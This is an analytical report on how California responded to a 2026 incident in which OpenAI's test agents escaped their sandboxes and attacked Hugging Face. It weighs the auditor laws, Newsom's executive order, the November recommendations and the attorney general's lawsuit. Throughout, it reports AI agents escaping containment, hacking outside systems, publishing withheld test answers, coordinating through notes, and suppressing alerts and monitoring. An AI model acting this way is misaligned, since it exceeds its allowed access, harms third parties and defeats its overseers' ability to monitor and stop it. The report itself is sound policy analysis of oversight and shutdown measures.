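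Dates are much less useful for identifying a cause. The July incident, Coxon's resignation, the Illinois audit law, Wiener's appeal and the lawmakers' June agreement to join the two bills all came before the signing, and any or none of them could have influenced Newsom. The resignation stands out because it came less than a day before the signing, but SB 813 was already on the governor's desk when Coxon posted, and he had played no part in getting it there.

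People also tend to credit recent events with the effects of older ones. Lieu's kill-switch bill was a response to the summer's hacks. After Coxon resigned, Lieu repeated the demand for a kill switch, and LaCasse's report connected it to the resignation. Someone who read only that report could easily conclude that Coxon had inspired the idea. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* of 15 September credited the resignation in its headline with propelling AI risk into the public eye, although its previous issue had covered two new reports on the Hugging Face attack.

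The published statements closest to the two laws, from OpenAI, McNerney and Newsom, did not name the July incident. That is only modest evidence against tracing the laws to it, because OpenAI had good reason to avoid naming its own failure, and a governor's statement on a bill rarely lists everything that influenced the decision. The link is also weakened because the people who named the incident that month were mostly asking for something else, such as a pact between companies, a Senate investigation or a slower pace of development.

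## What officials, commentators and polls say about the cause

The order of events can rule out some causes, but it can't explain why Newsom signed the auditor laws. The most direct public evidence of his reasons is statements by him and the bills' authors, followed by news coverage of the signing. Many of these statements sound more causal than they are. A politician who cites an incident to justify a law, or a reporter who writes that the law came "after" the incident to give the order of events, isn't claiming that the governor would have acted differently without it.

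### What Newsom and the bills' authors said

Newsom alone decided whether to sign the bills. In a remark quoted by StateScoop, he said the concerns raised in recent incidents "reinforce what California has long recognized", that AI is promising but needs safeguards. By his own account, the incidents added to a case for safeguards that he had already accepted.

It isn't clear which incidents he meant. According to Gizmodo, he was answering Politico's question about Coxon, but his answer seems to have been at least partly prepared. Gizmodo also quoted him asking the federal government for national rules "that match the urgency of this moment", and the official announcement uses the same words. If he was giving Politico prepared text, the question reveals little about what he meant. "Concerns raised" fits Coxon's warning, but "incidents" fits the summer's break-ins better than it fits one resignation.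 The phrase could refer to both.

The claim that California had "long recognized" the need for safeguards is partly true. In March, four months before the attack on Hugging Face, Newsom told Axios (2026) "I'm not a 'doomer'" but said he believed in guardrails. He had also signed SB 53 the previous year, but he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits. Xinhua recalled his objection that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether it was being used in a high-risk setting. The July incident exposed a weakness in that objection, because the model that did most of the damage was still in testing and no customer was using it. Newsom didn't mention this when he signed the auditor laws.

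Sen. Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813 but did not make the final decision on it. In a release from his office, he said that "just this week we learned" of real threats to humanity from powerful AI working with agents. That news could explain the signing at most, because he had introduced the bill 18 months earlier. He also gave two older reasons in the release, federal inaction and the advice of Newsom's expert panel. The panel's advice dates from 2025 and is a good reason for Newsom in particular to sign.

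Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, had questioned state officials about the break-in only a month before. But the comment CBS News carried was about conflicts of interest: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". That argument would have applied to AI companies in any recent year. Broadcasters choose which remarks to use, so she may still have had the incident in mind.

The most explicit claim of cause from people close to a decision concerns a different bill, the Senate safety bill. LaCasse cited unnamed sources who said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for it. They spoke only two days after he resigned, while the senators were still negotiating, so they may have had an interest in making the bill sound urgent. They may also have given the resignation too much credit because it was recent. On 24 July, Hashim had reported that Senator Ted Cruz, one of the three negotiators,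 was considering legislation on "catastrophic risk" for a committee session in August, so the resignation may have revived or sped up an idea Cruz already had.

### What reporters and commentators claimed

The clearest statement linking Newsom's actions to the escapes came nine days after he signed the auditor laws. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, wrote that the governor had "sought in recent weeks to respond to several incidents" in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents left their test environments and attacked outside systems. This is Kuang's claim about Newsom's motive, and "recent weeks" could include the signing of the auditor laws.

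But Kuang was reporting on an executive order that Newsom issued that day, and the sentence doesn't make clear which of Newsom's actions were the response. It also refers to several incidents at two companies. Kuang attributed Newsom's new interest in tougher measures to public alarm over possible catastrophes, such as AI creating a biological weapon or bringing down the power grid, neither of which the agents attempted in July.

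Most other accounts make weaker claims, as their wording shows.

| Source | What the writer connected with the laws or the need for rules | Words used | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang | Several escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents | "to respond to several incidents" | Cause, but of Newsom's actions in general |
| Gizmodo | Coxon's resignation | "after that spooky story" | Order of events, with a hint of cause |
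| LaCasse | The summer's cyberattacks | "following recent high-profile cyber incidents" | Order of events, for lawmakers in general |
| Bailey | The attack on Hugging Face | "should create the urgency" | Justification, written six weeks before the signing |
| StateScoop | AI's growing role in government and infrastructure | "more deeply embedded in government services" | Background |
| CBS News | AI's spread through work and daily life | "increasingly common" | Background |
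| Xinhua | No particular event | None | None |

LaCasse's article is the one most easily read as tracing the whole week's events to the July incident. Its headline, that autonomous cyberattacks "fuel" interest in AI, is a causal claim about Congress. LaCasse explained California's actions differently, writing that the state was trying to lead on AI as it had earlier led on privacy law. Citing the headline to explain the auditor laws therefore misapplies it.

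When Bailey called for standards in July, he was recommending a response, not predicting legislation. The call can be mistaken for a prediction because SB 813, which had already passed the Senate by then, deals with one of the subjects Bailey named, the evaluation of AI risks.

Several reporters in September focused mainly on the resignation. A Sacramento Bee headline listed in Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) tied Newsom's hints of further rules to "Anthropic researcher's resignation". Reporters did mention the attack on Hugging Face when a proposal dealt with attacks of that kind. In November, for example, Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) described the governor's new plan as a way to reduce the risk of a similar incident.

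Politicians often treated the incident as proof of what they already believed. In July, according to Hashim, Representative Nathaniel Moran used it to promote an incident reporting bill, while Representative Pramila Jayapal wanted enforcers to be able to shut down out-of-control AI. Hashim wrote that the timing of the Frontier Act "couldn't be better".

Politicians on both sides of the argument over SB 1047 also did not say that the break-in had changed their minds about state regulation. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, told Mission Local that the attack showed Newsom's veto had been a mistake, because in national security "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do". Wiener, whose campaign for Congress had hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, said his critics had been wrong. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro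 Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets. Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level and wanted a new institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident.

### The other agent incidents

By the time of the signing, Newsom could have cited several incidents. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role at Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that another of its models had escaped a sandbox and published its solutions to a test on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although researchers had asked for the solutions to stay private. Anthropic then found the three cases in its own test logs, and Meta also disclosed unauthorised behaviour by its agents. On 4 September, five days before the signing, Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously unknown incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Byoviral listed a fourth incident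 at Anthropic among the stories circulating around the day after the signing.

An earlier warning came from an authorised test. In April, according to KQED, a researcher testing an early Mythos model from Anthropic dared it to get out of a closed system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do.

These incidents are alternative explanations to the Hugging Face incident, but they are not entirely separate from it. Anthropic reviewed its logs because of OpenAI's announcement, so the July incident is partly responsible for any alarm Anthropic's findings caused. The announcement can't have prompted OpenAI's disclosure of the GitHub incident, which came a day earlier. The German case happened in May, but attention to Hugging Face may have encouraged reporters to look for similar cases.

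There is good reason to think the Hugging Face incident mattered more than the others. Nathan Calvin of Encode told KQED in July that it was "the first very big example" of a highly capable model escaping in a way that harmed another company. It involved hundreds of agents and an identifiable victim, and two detailed reports on it had come out in late August. When Newsom spoke of "recent incidents" in September, he very likely had it in mind. It was therefore probably part of his justification, but that doesn't show whether it affected his decision or how much it mattered compared with the others.

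Employees of leading AI companies were also adding to the pressure. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 of them had signed a letter calling for slower development. A governor could have found the letter more worrying than any one break-in, since the signatories knew the technology and had jobs to lose.

### Washington, other states and the presidential race

Newsom, McNerney and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois all complained about federal inaction. In a statement on Illinois's audit law, quoted by StateScoop, Pritzker said the federal government was "unwilling to step in" and that states therefore had to protect people. He had signed that law before the attack on Hugging Face, so a governor could find this reason persuasive without the incident. But federal inaction had gone on for years, so it helps explain why states legislate on AI at all much more than why Newsom signed on 9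 September.

The Frontier Act, a federal proposal new that summer, would block state laws on third-party auditing, independent verification, transparency and incident reporting, according to Hashim. That could have given California a reason to enact its own scheme before Congress acted, or it could equally have made the scheme look like a waste of effort. Newsom cited neither consideration, and in the same announcement he asked Congress for national rules.

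Newsom's expected 2028 presidential run is a more substantial alternative explanation. He was under pressure from both sides before July. In Piedmont Exedra's *‘Be on the right side of history’*, a union leader warned that members would not be keen to campaign for a candidate who ignored the technology "taking away their jobs". California also faced a projected $18 billion budget deficit and was relying more on AI for tax revenue. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had set up political committees to support AI-friendly candidates. In May, Smith (2026), in *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI*, described him as "walking a very fine political line".

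Newsom would have had good political reasons to sign the auditor laws even without the July incident. He could call them a national first, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed them. They placed no duty on the companies. The laws did little for the unions, whose main worry was jobs, but they gave him something to show on AI safety.

The incident could still be a cause if Newsom acted out of ambition, because candidates gain more from being seen to act when the news is frightening. By 18 September, Curi (2026), in *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*, was describing Newsom as "getting louder on AI" and Democratic contenders as seizing on the alarm. If that is right, the break-in may have influenced Newsom through voters, whether or not it worried him. Testing this would require evidence of what voters thought and what had changed their minds.

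### What the polls can show

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data included that result in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), a comparison of five surveys that all showed the same overall pattern.

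These results show where opinion stood after a summer of bad news, but a single poll can't show whether it had changed. To measure a change, pollsters have to ask comparable samples an identically worded question at different times. Comparing the 64% with an earlier answer to a different question would mix any change in opinion with the effect of the wording.

Even matching polls from June and October could not show that the Hugging Face attack caused a rise in concern. Between those dates people also heard about the other escapes, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace. Some may have become more worried for reasons unrelated to safety, such as losing work to AI. Narrowing down the cause would require at least one more poll, taken between 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its role, and 8 September, when Coxon resigned. A jump in concern by mid-August would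 suggest that the summer's incidents were responsible, while a jump only in mid-September would suggest Coxon or Amodei. The extra poll still couldn't isolate the effect of the Hugging Face attack, because several agent incidents became public between June and mid-August.

The wording of the poll questions also leaves the cause unclear, since people can think AI is developing too fast because of jobs, schools or electricity bills. The question about human survival is closer to Coxon's warning than to a break-in that hurt nobody, and the 73% includes people who were only somewhat concerned as well as those who were very concerned. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Politico that AI was consistently one of the top issues when he talked to voters, but that doesn't show what about AI worried them.

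The national polls measure public concern over the July incident, but they don't show that this concern reached Newsom or affected his decision. The AP-NORC results came out a month after he signed, so he can't have been reacting to them. He could have sensed the same mood earlier, from the press or from meeting voters, and a presidential candidate would have reason to care about opinion outside California.

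### Would Newsom have signed without the incident?

There is little evidence for the strong version of the signing claim, that Newsom would have vetoed the laws without the incident. He favoured guardrails in March, his own panel had recommended outside assessment, and the two leading AI companies wanted him to sign. Nothing in his remark about recent incidents suggests that he had been undecided.

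AB 1405 was the more vulnerable of the two bills because it would cost the state millions of dollars a year and several business groups still opposed it. The state was short of money, so Newsom could have vetoed the bill over its cost without seeming hostile to AI safety. That veto would have been harder to defend after agents escaped that summer. This is the best argument that the incident affected the outcome, but nobody is known to have been considering a veto.

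The weaker claim, that the incident made Newsom sign SB 813 sooner, is more plausible. Daily Journal's *Newsom faces final decisions on AI, social media bills* (2026) reported on 3 September that hundreds of bills were awaiting his decision. He signed SB 813 within a day of receiving it, so he or his staff may have prioritized it. But he signed 13 bills on children and technology the next day, at an event in Sausalito, so he may have been handling technology bills in batches.

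If something in the news did hurry Newsom, it was more likely Coxon's resignation than the July attack on Hugging Face. The resignation was less than a day old and was what Politico asked him about, whereas OpenAI had admitted its role in the attack seven weeks before. The attack may have made people more willing to take Coxon seriously, and Newsom probably counted it among his "recent incidents". Based on the public statements, it is reasonable to call the July incident part of his case for signing, but not the reason he signed. An account from someone who took part in the decision, or a staff memo advising him on the bills, could still show otherwise.

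## What California did about the incident after the signing

California officials began three actions after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September, state agencies released recommendations under it two months later, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. These actions show more about how the state responds to such an attack than the two auditor bills do, because both bills existed long before it.

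### Newsom's order of 18 September

Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom told state agencies to draw up changes to California's AI safety laws. Under the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the Government Operations Agency had until 16 November to send him recommendations, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services (OES) and national experts. It had to assess whether at least four changes were technically feasible and likely to work:

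- making every large frontier developer host an independent verification organisation (IVO) in its laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file, against standards an IVO considers adequate;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works;
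- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as those companies had recently reported.

State officials had concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July break-in. The auditor laws had not changed the law's definition of a reportable incident, and Newsom now wanted to change it to cover such cases.

Some of the other ideas were older than the order. Kuang pointed out that two years earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a kill-switch requirement. Six days before the order, Amodei had proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies. So even when officials were plainly responding to runaway agents, they used proposals that other people had already made.

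The order placed no new duty on OpenAI or any other developer, because that would take legislation. It immediately brought forward two deadlines in the auditor laws. The agency must now publish its rules for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. It must have the register of auditors ready by 1 December 2027, 13 months before AB 1405's deadline. A developer looking for an IVO in the summer of 2027 would have a better chance of finding one, although Newsom set no date for designating the first IVO. The order doesn't change the date in 2029 when registration becomes compulsory.

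Newsom couldn't have sped up the schedule when he signed the bills, because a governor can only sign or veto a policy bill as written. His decision to speed it up nine days later is fairly good evidence that he had come to see auditing as more urgent. It is weaker evidence that the Hugging Face attack in particular was the reason, because by then he had also seen the reaction to Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

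The order also contains Newsom's most direct explanation of his actions that month. Just after mentioning the auditor laws, he wrote that his "recent actions occurred against the backdrop of revelations" that people were apparently trying to make biological weapons with AI, and that agents, sometimes in groups, had defeated security controls and hacked other companies.

On a natural reading, "my recent actions" includes signing the auditor laws. The passage is therefore stronger evidence than Newsom's earlier remark about "recent incidents", because it describes the incidents he meant. His description of agents working together to hack a company fits the Hugging Face attack well. But he named no company, and he wrote that some of the hacking had gone undetected for months, whereas Hugging Face caught its intruders within days. That detail better fits other cases, such as the German website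 that agents hijacked in May. "Backdrop" is also a weaker word than "reason". The passage supports counting the July incident as part of Newsom's case for signing, but it doesn't show that he would have refused to sign without it.

### The November recommendations

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

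The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), listed the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification while the companies train, develop and deploy their models. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents. The state would gain the power to order emergency shutdowns and to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

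Independent testing during training matters most for preventing another incident like July's. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never released, and the agents had started leaving notes for one another during training in May. A rule that covered only finished products would not have applied to either. Under the auditor laws, a developer can decline to have its unreleased models or its training examined.

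SB 813 provided for state safety standards until late August, when legislators removed the commission that would have written them. Newsom's September order didn't restore those standards, since it would have let an IVO decide which standards were adequate. The November report went further by having the government write the minimum rules and independent bodies check compliance.

AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, welcomed that combination in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions that Newsom's office published the next day. The office chose favourable reactions, so the collection is a poor guide to how much support the report had, but it is useful for the details people picked out. AVERI, for example, agreed that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever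 its revenue. SB 53's heavier duties currently depend on revenue, which could leave out a well-funded company with few customers.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the reporting proposals were close to ideal on a first reading, but warned that much would depend on the legislation's wording. SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident shows why the wording matters.

Bullock also noted that the report left the legislature to decide who would select and pay the evaluators. Compulsory testing would stop a company from avoiding audits, but a company that could choose its own evaluator might still look for a lenient one. Legislators may need time to settle this. In early October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described lawmakers as still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls.

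The proposed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, has little to do with the July incident. Recursive self-improvement played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Newsom hadn't listed it among his questions in September. Bullock described the proposal as a ban, while the governor's office described it as a power to set a cap. Its inclusion suggests that the state was now also responding to the fears about self-improving AI that Coxon and Amodei had raised.

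The governor's office gave both concerns as reasons for acting. In November, it cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but it did not name Hugging Face. The July attack was by then the best-known example of a larger problem. Kuang's September report had mentioned "several" incidents, and the change to "dozens" also makes it harder to attribute the state's action to any one of them.

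### When the state could order a shutdown

The shutdown power got most of the attention. According to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, state officials could order the immediate shutdown of a system they considered dangerous if it had gone wrong and the company refused to contain it. Companies would also have to prepare procedures for shutting down a model, and someone would have to verify them.

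On that description, the state could not have used the power in July. For most of the attack, OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, and it didn't refuse to contain them. The power also depends on officials knowing about the emergency, and the attack was over by the time the public knew whose agents were responsible. A wider duty to report, or an evaluator working at OpenAI when staff let the June test continue, would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in.

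The requirement for companies to have working shutdown procedures is more relevant. OpenAI was slow to stop the runs on 19 July, and it later found that it had missed one version when it shut down the research model family. Testing the procedure beforehand could plausibly have helped with both problems.

The main objection to the state's power is that nobody has yet defined when officials could use it. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers published on 23 November, criticized California's recommendations and similar federal proposals on this ground. Its questions were what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who would have authority to order one, and whether anyone had tested the procedure.

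These questions are hard because officials could cut off a service that hospitals and businesses rely on if they acted on a false alarm, but might be too late if they waited until they were sure. In July, agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, which is very little time for a state office to receive a report, understand it and issue an order.

Supporters' partial answer is that letting the company act first reduces the risk that officials will shut down a system over a problem its developer is already fixing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also welcomed a proposed power to require corrective action, which might give officials an option between a shutdown and doing nothing. Bullock had expected the kill-switch proposal to be "kind of silly", but was pleasantly surprised by the report's discussion of how such powers should work. The legislature hasn't written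 a trigger into law, and none of this replaces one.

A shutdown order also has limits that better drafting can't remove. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. An order could have reached the models used in July because they ran on OpenAI's systems, but it might achieve little against an attacker using a downloaded model.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta's office started investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The office announced the investigation in September, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and made the subpoena public the next day. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court.

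The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Because these laws are not specific to AI, the state could act against OpenAI without waiting for new legislation. However, it has to prove more than it would under a specific safety rule, such as a requirement to isolate dangerous tests.

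The unfair competition claim depends largely on what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company promised to test its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but kept running tests despite evidence that its safeguards weren't good enough. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which the California Attorney General's Office published to announce the suit, Bonta argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

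Bonta also calls talk of rogue AI a science fiction fantasy. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. The security specialists made a similar argument in July, and OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings considerably supports it.

No court has made findings on the complaint, and the evidence for its allegations varies.

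| What Bonta alleges | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days | The companies' and outside researchers' accounts agree |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks | OpenAI's August report describes an observation in late May and an alert on 27 June |
| OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack | OpenAI's August report gives a different order: its own alert on 19 July, then contact between the companies that revealed the link |
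| OpenAI has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Bonta says OpenAI admitted this to his office; the company had publicly disclosed far fewer cases |
| OpenAI broke its own policies and put growth before safety | The public investigations did not set out to answer this |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively |

The disagreement over how OpenAI found out matters because Bonta's argument about poor monitoring is stronger if the company noticed nothing until its victim called. The disagreement may still prove minor. Bonta could be relying on something OpenAI told investigators, or he may have simplified the sequence of events.

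The most important new allegation is the figure of 80 incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid serious attacks, because some of the other cases may have been small or may never have left its own systems, and SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that meet its narrow definition. But outsiders can't judge how serious those cases were without the details, which Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

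Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information, as well as Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. These later events particularly help the nuisance claim, because OpenAI could describe a single attack in July as a problem it had since fixed, but a series of incidents suggests that the danger continues.

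Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He is also seeking the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from those practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI could easily pay. The total would be far higher if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement about safety. In either case, an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

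OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its talks with the attorney general's office. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, described the safeguards OpenAI had promised in August, including tighter limits on internet access.

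OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit as a criticism of policy, because Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems and a court order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic. The complaint is weaker as a defence in court, where Bonta has to show what OpenAI knew, did and promised. OpenAI's new safeguards are a better argument against a far-reaching order, if the company can show that they work.

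The case had barely begun by early December. California normally gives defendants 30 days to respond after being served with the complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due until mid-December at the earliest.

### Should a state be doing this?

The lawsuit uses existing California laws, but most of the November recommendations need new ones. The usual objection to state AI laws is that companies could face 50 different sets of rules. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which draws on the Hugging Face attack, calls for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability. It also supports stronger safety and security standards across the industry and mentions OpenAI's work with state governments, so OpenAI is objecting to inconsistent rules more than to state regulation itself.

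Duplication is a drawback, since a large developer could face one compulsory audit in Illinois and continuous testing in California, with different reports due to each state. But the two states could accept much of the same evidence. SB 813 already requires the agency to try to let companies reuse similar audits, and the legislature could apply the same principle to a compulsory scheme.

The objection would be stronger if Congress were about to pass a national law. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argued that without one, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect people. In September, Kuang thought federal regulation was unlikely because President Trump wanted faster development to compete with China and had dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", so a state that waited for Congress might wait a long time. Congress could still override California's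 laws, as the proposed Frontier Act would do for state laws on auditing and incident reporting.

Opponents might also object that California officials would be setting rules for products people use everywhere. Ziosi and coauthors wrote that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 have consequences across the United States and abroad. That reach calls for care, but it is also why a single state's rules can be worthwhile. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so a rule about testing there would cover much of the work most likely to cause another incident like July's. It would not cover a laboratory in China, and a company could move some tests elsewhere if the law applied only to work done in the state.

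Newsom may leave these questions to his successor. In September, he raised the possibility of a special legislative session, but he had not called one when the recommendations came out in November, and AVERI urged him to do so or use the powers he already had. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature from January on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", but there was no bill yet. On 23 November, the Bureau of AI article noted that none of the emergency proposals it discussed had become law.

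### How the later actions compare with the auditor laws

The auditor laws do poorly on three things we would expect of a direct response to the July incident: naming it, beginning after it and addressing what went wrong.

| Action | Does it name the incident? | Did it begin afterwards? | Does it address what failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor laws | No | No, both bills date from February 2025 | Only if a developer chooses to have an audit |
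| Executive order | Not by name, but Newsom cites agents hacking other companies | Yes | It asks for proposals on reporting, outside evaluation and shutdown |
| November recommendations | Not by name in the announcement, which cites dozens of escapes | Yes | They would widen reporting and require testing during training, if legislators adopt them |
| Lawsuit | Yes, at the centre of the complaint | Yes | It asks a court to change how OpenAI tests models, if Bonta wins |

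Only the lawsuit is clearly about Hugging Face, because Newsom was responding to several incidents and, by November, also to fears about self-improving AI. Naming the incident is the least reliable of the three tests. A politician can name an incident while promoting an unrelated bill. The order's request for a new definition of reportable incidents closely fits the July case, though Newsom never names it.

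The comparison is a little unfair to the legislators. OpenAI disclosed its role only about six weeks before they finished with the auditor bills and published its full report with four days left, whereas Newsom and Bonta had the autumn to act. Drafting compulsory testing rules would have taken longer than the legislators had. Widening SB 53's definition of a reportable incident would have been much simpler. OpenAI had asked for a stronger SB 53 on 21 August, and legislators found time over the following week to rewrite large parts of both auditor bills.
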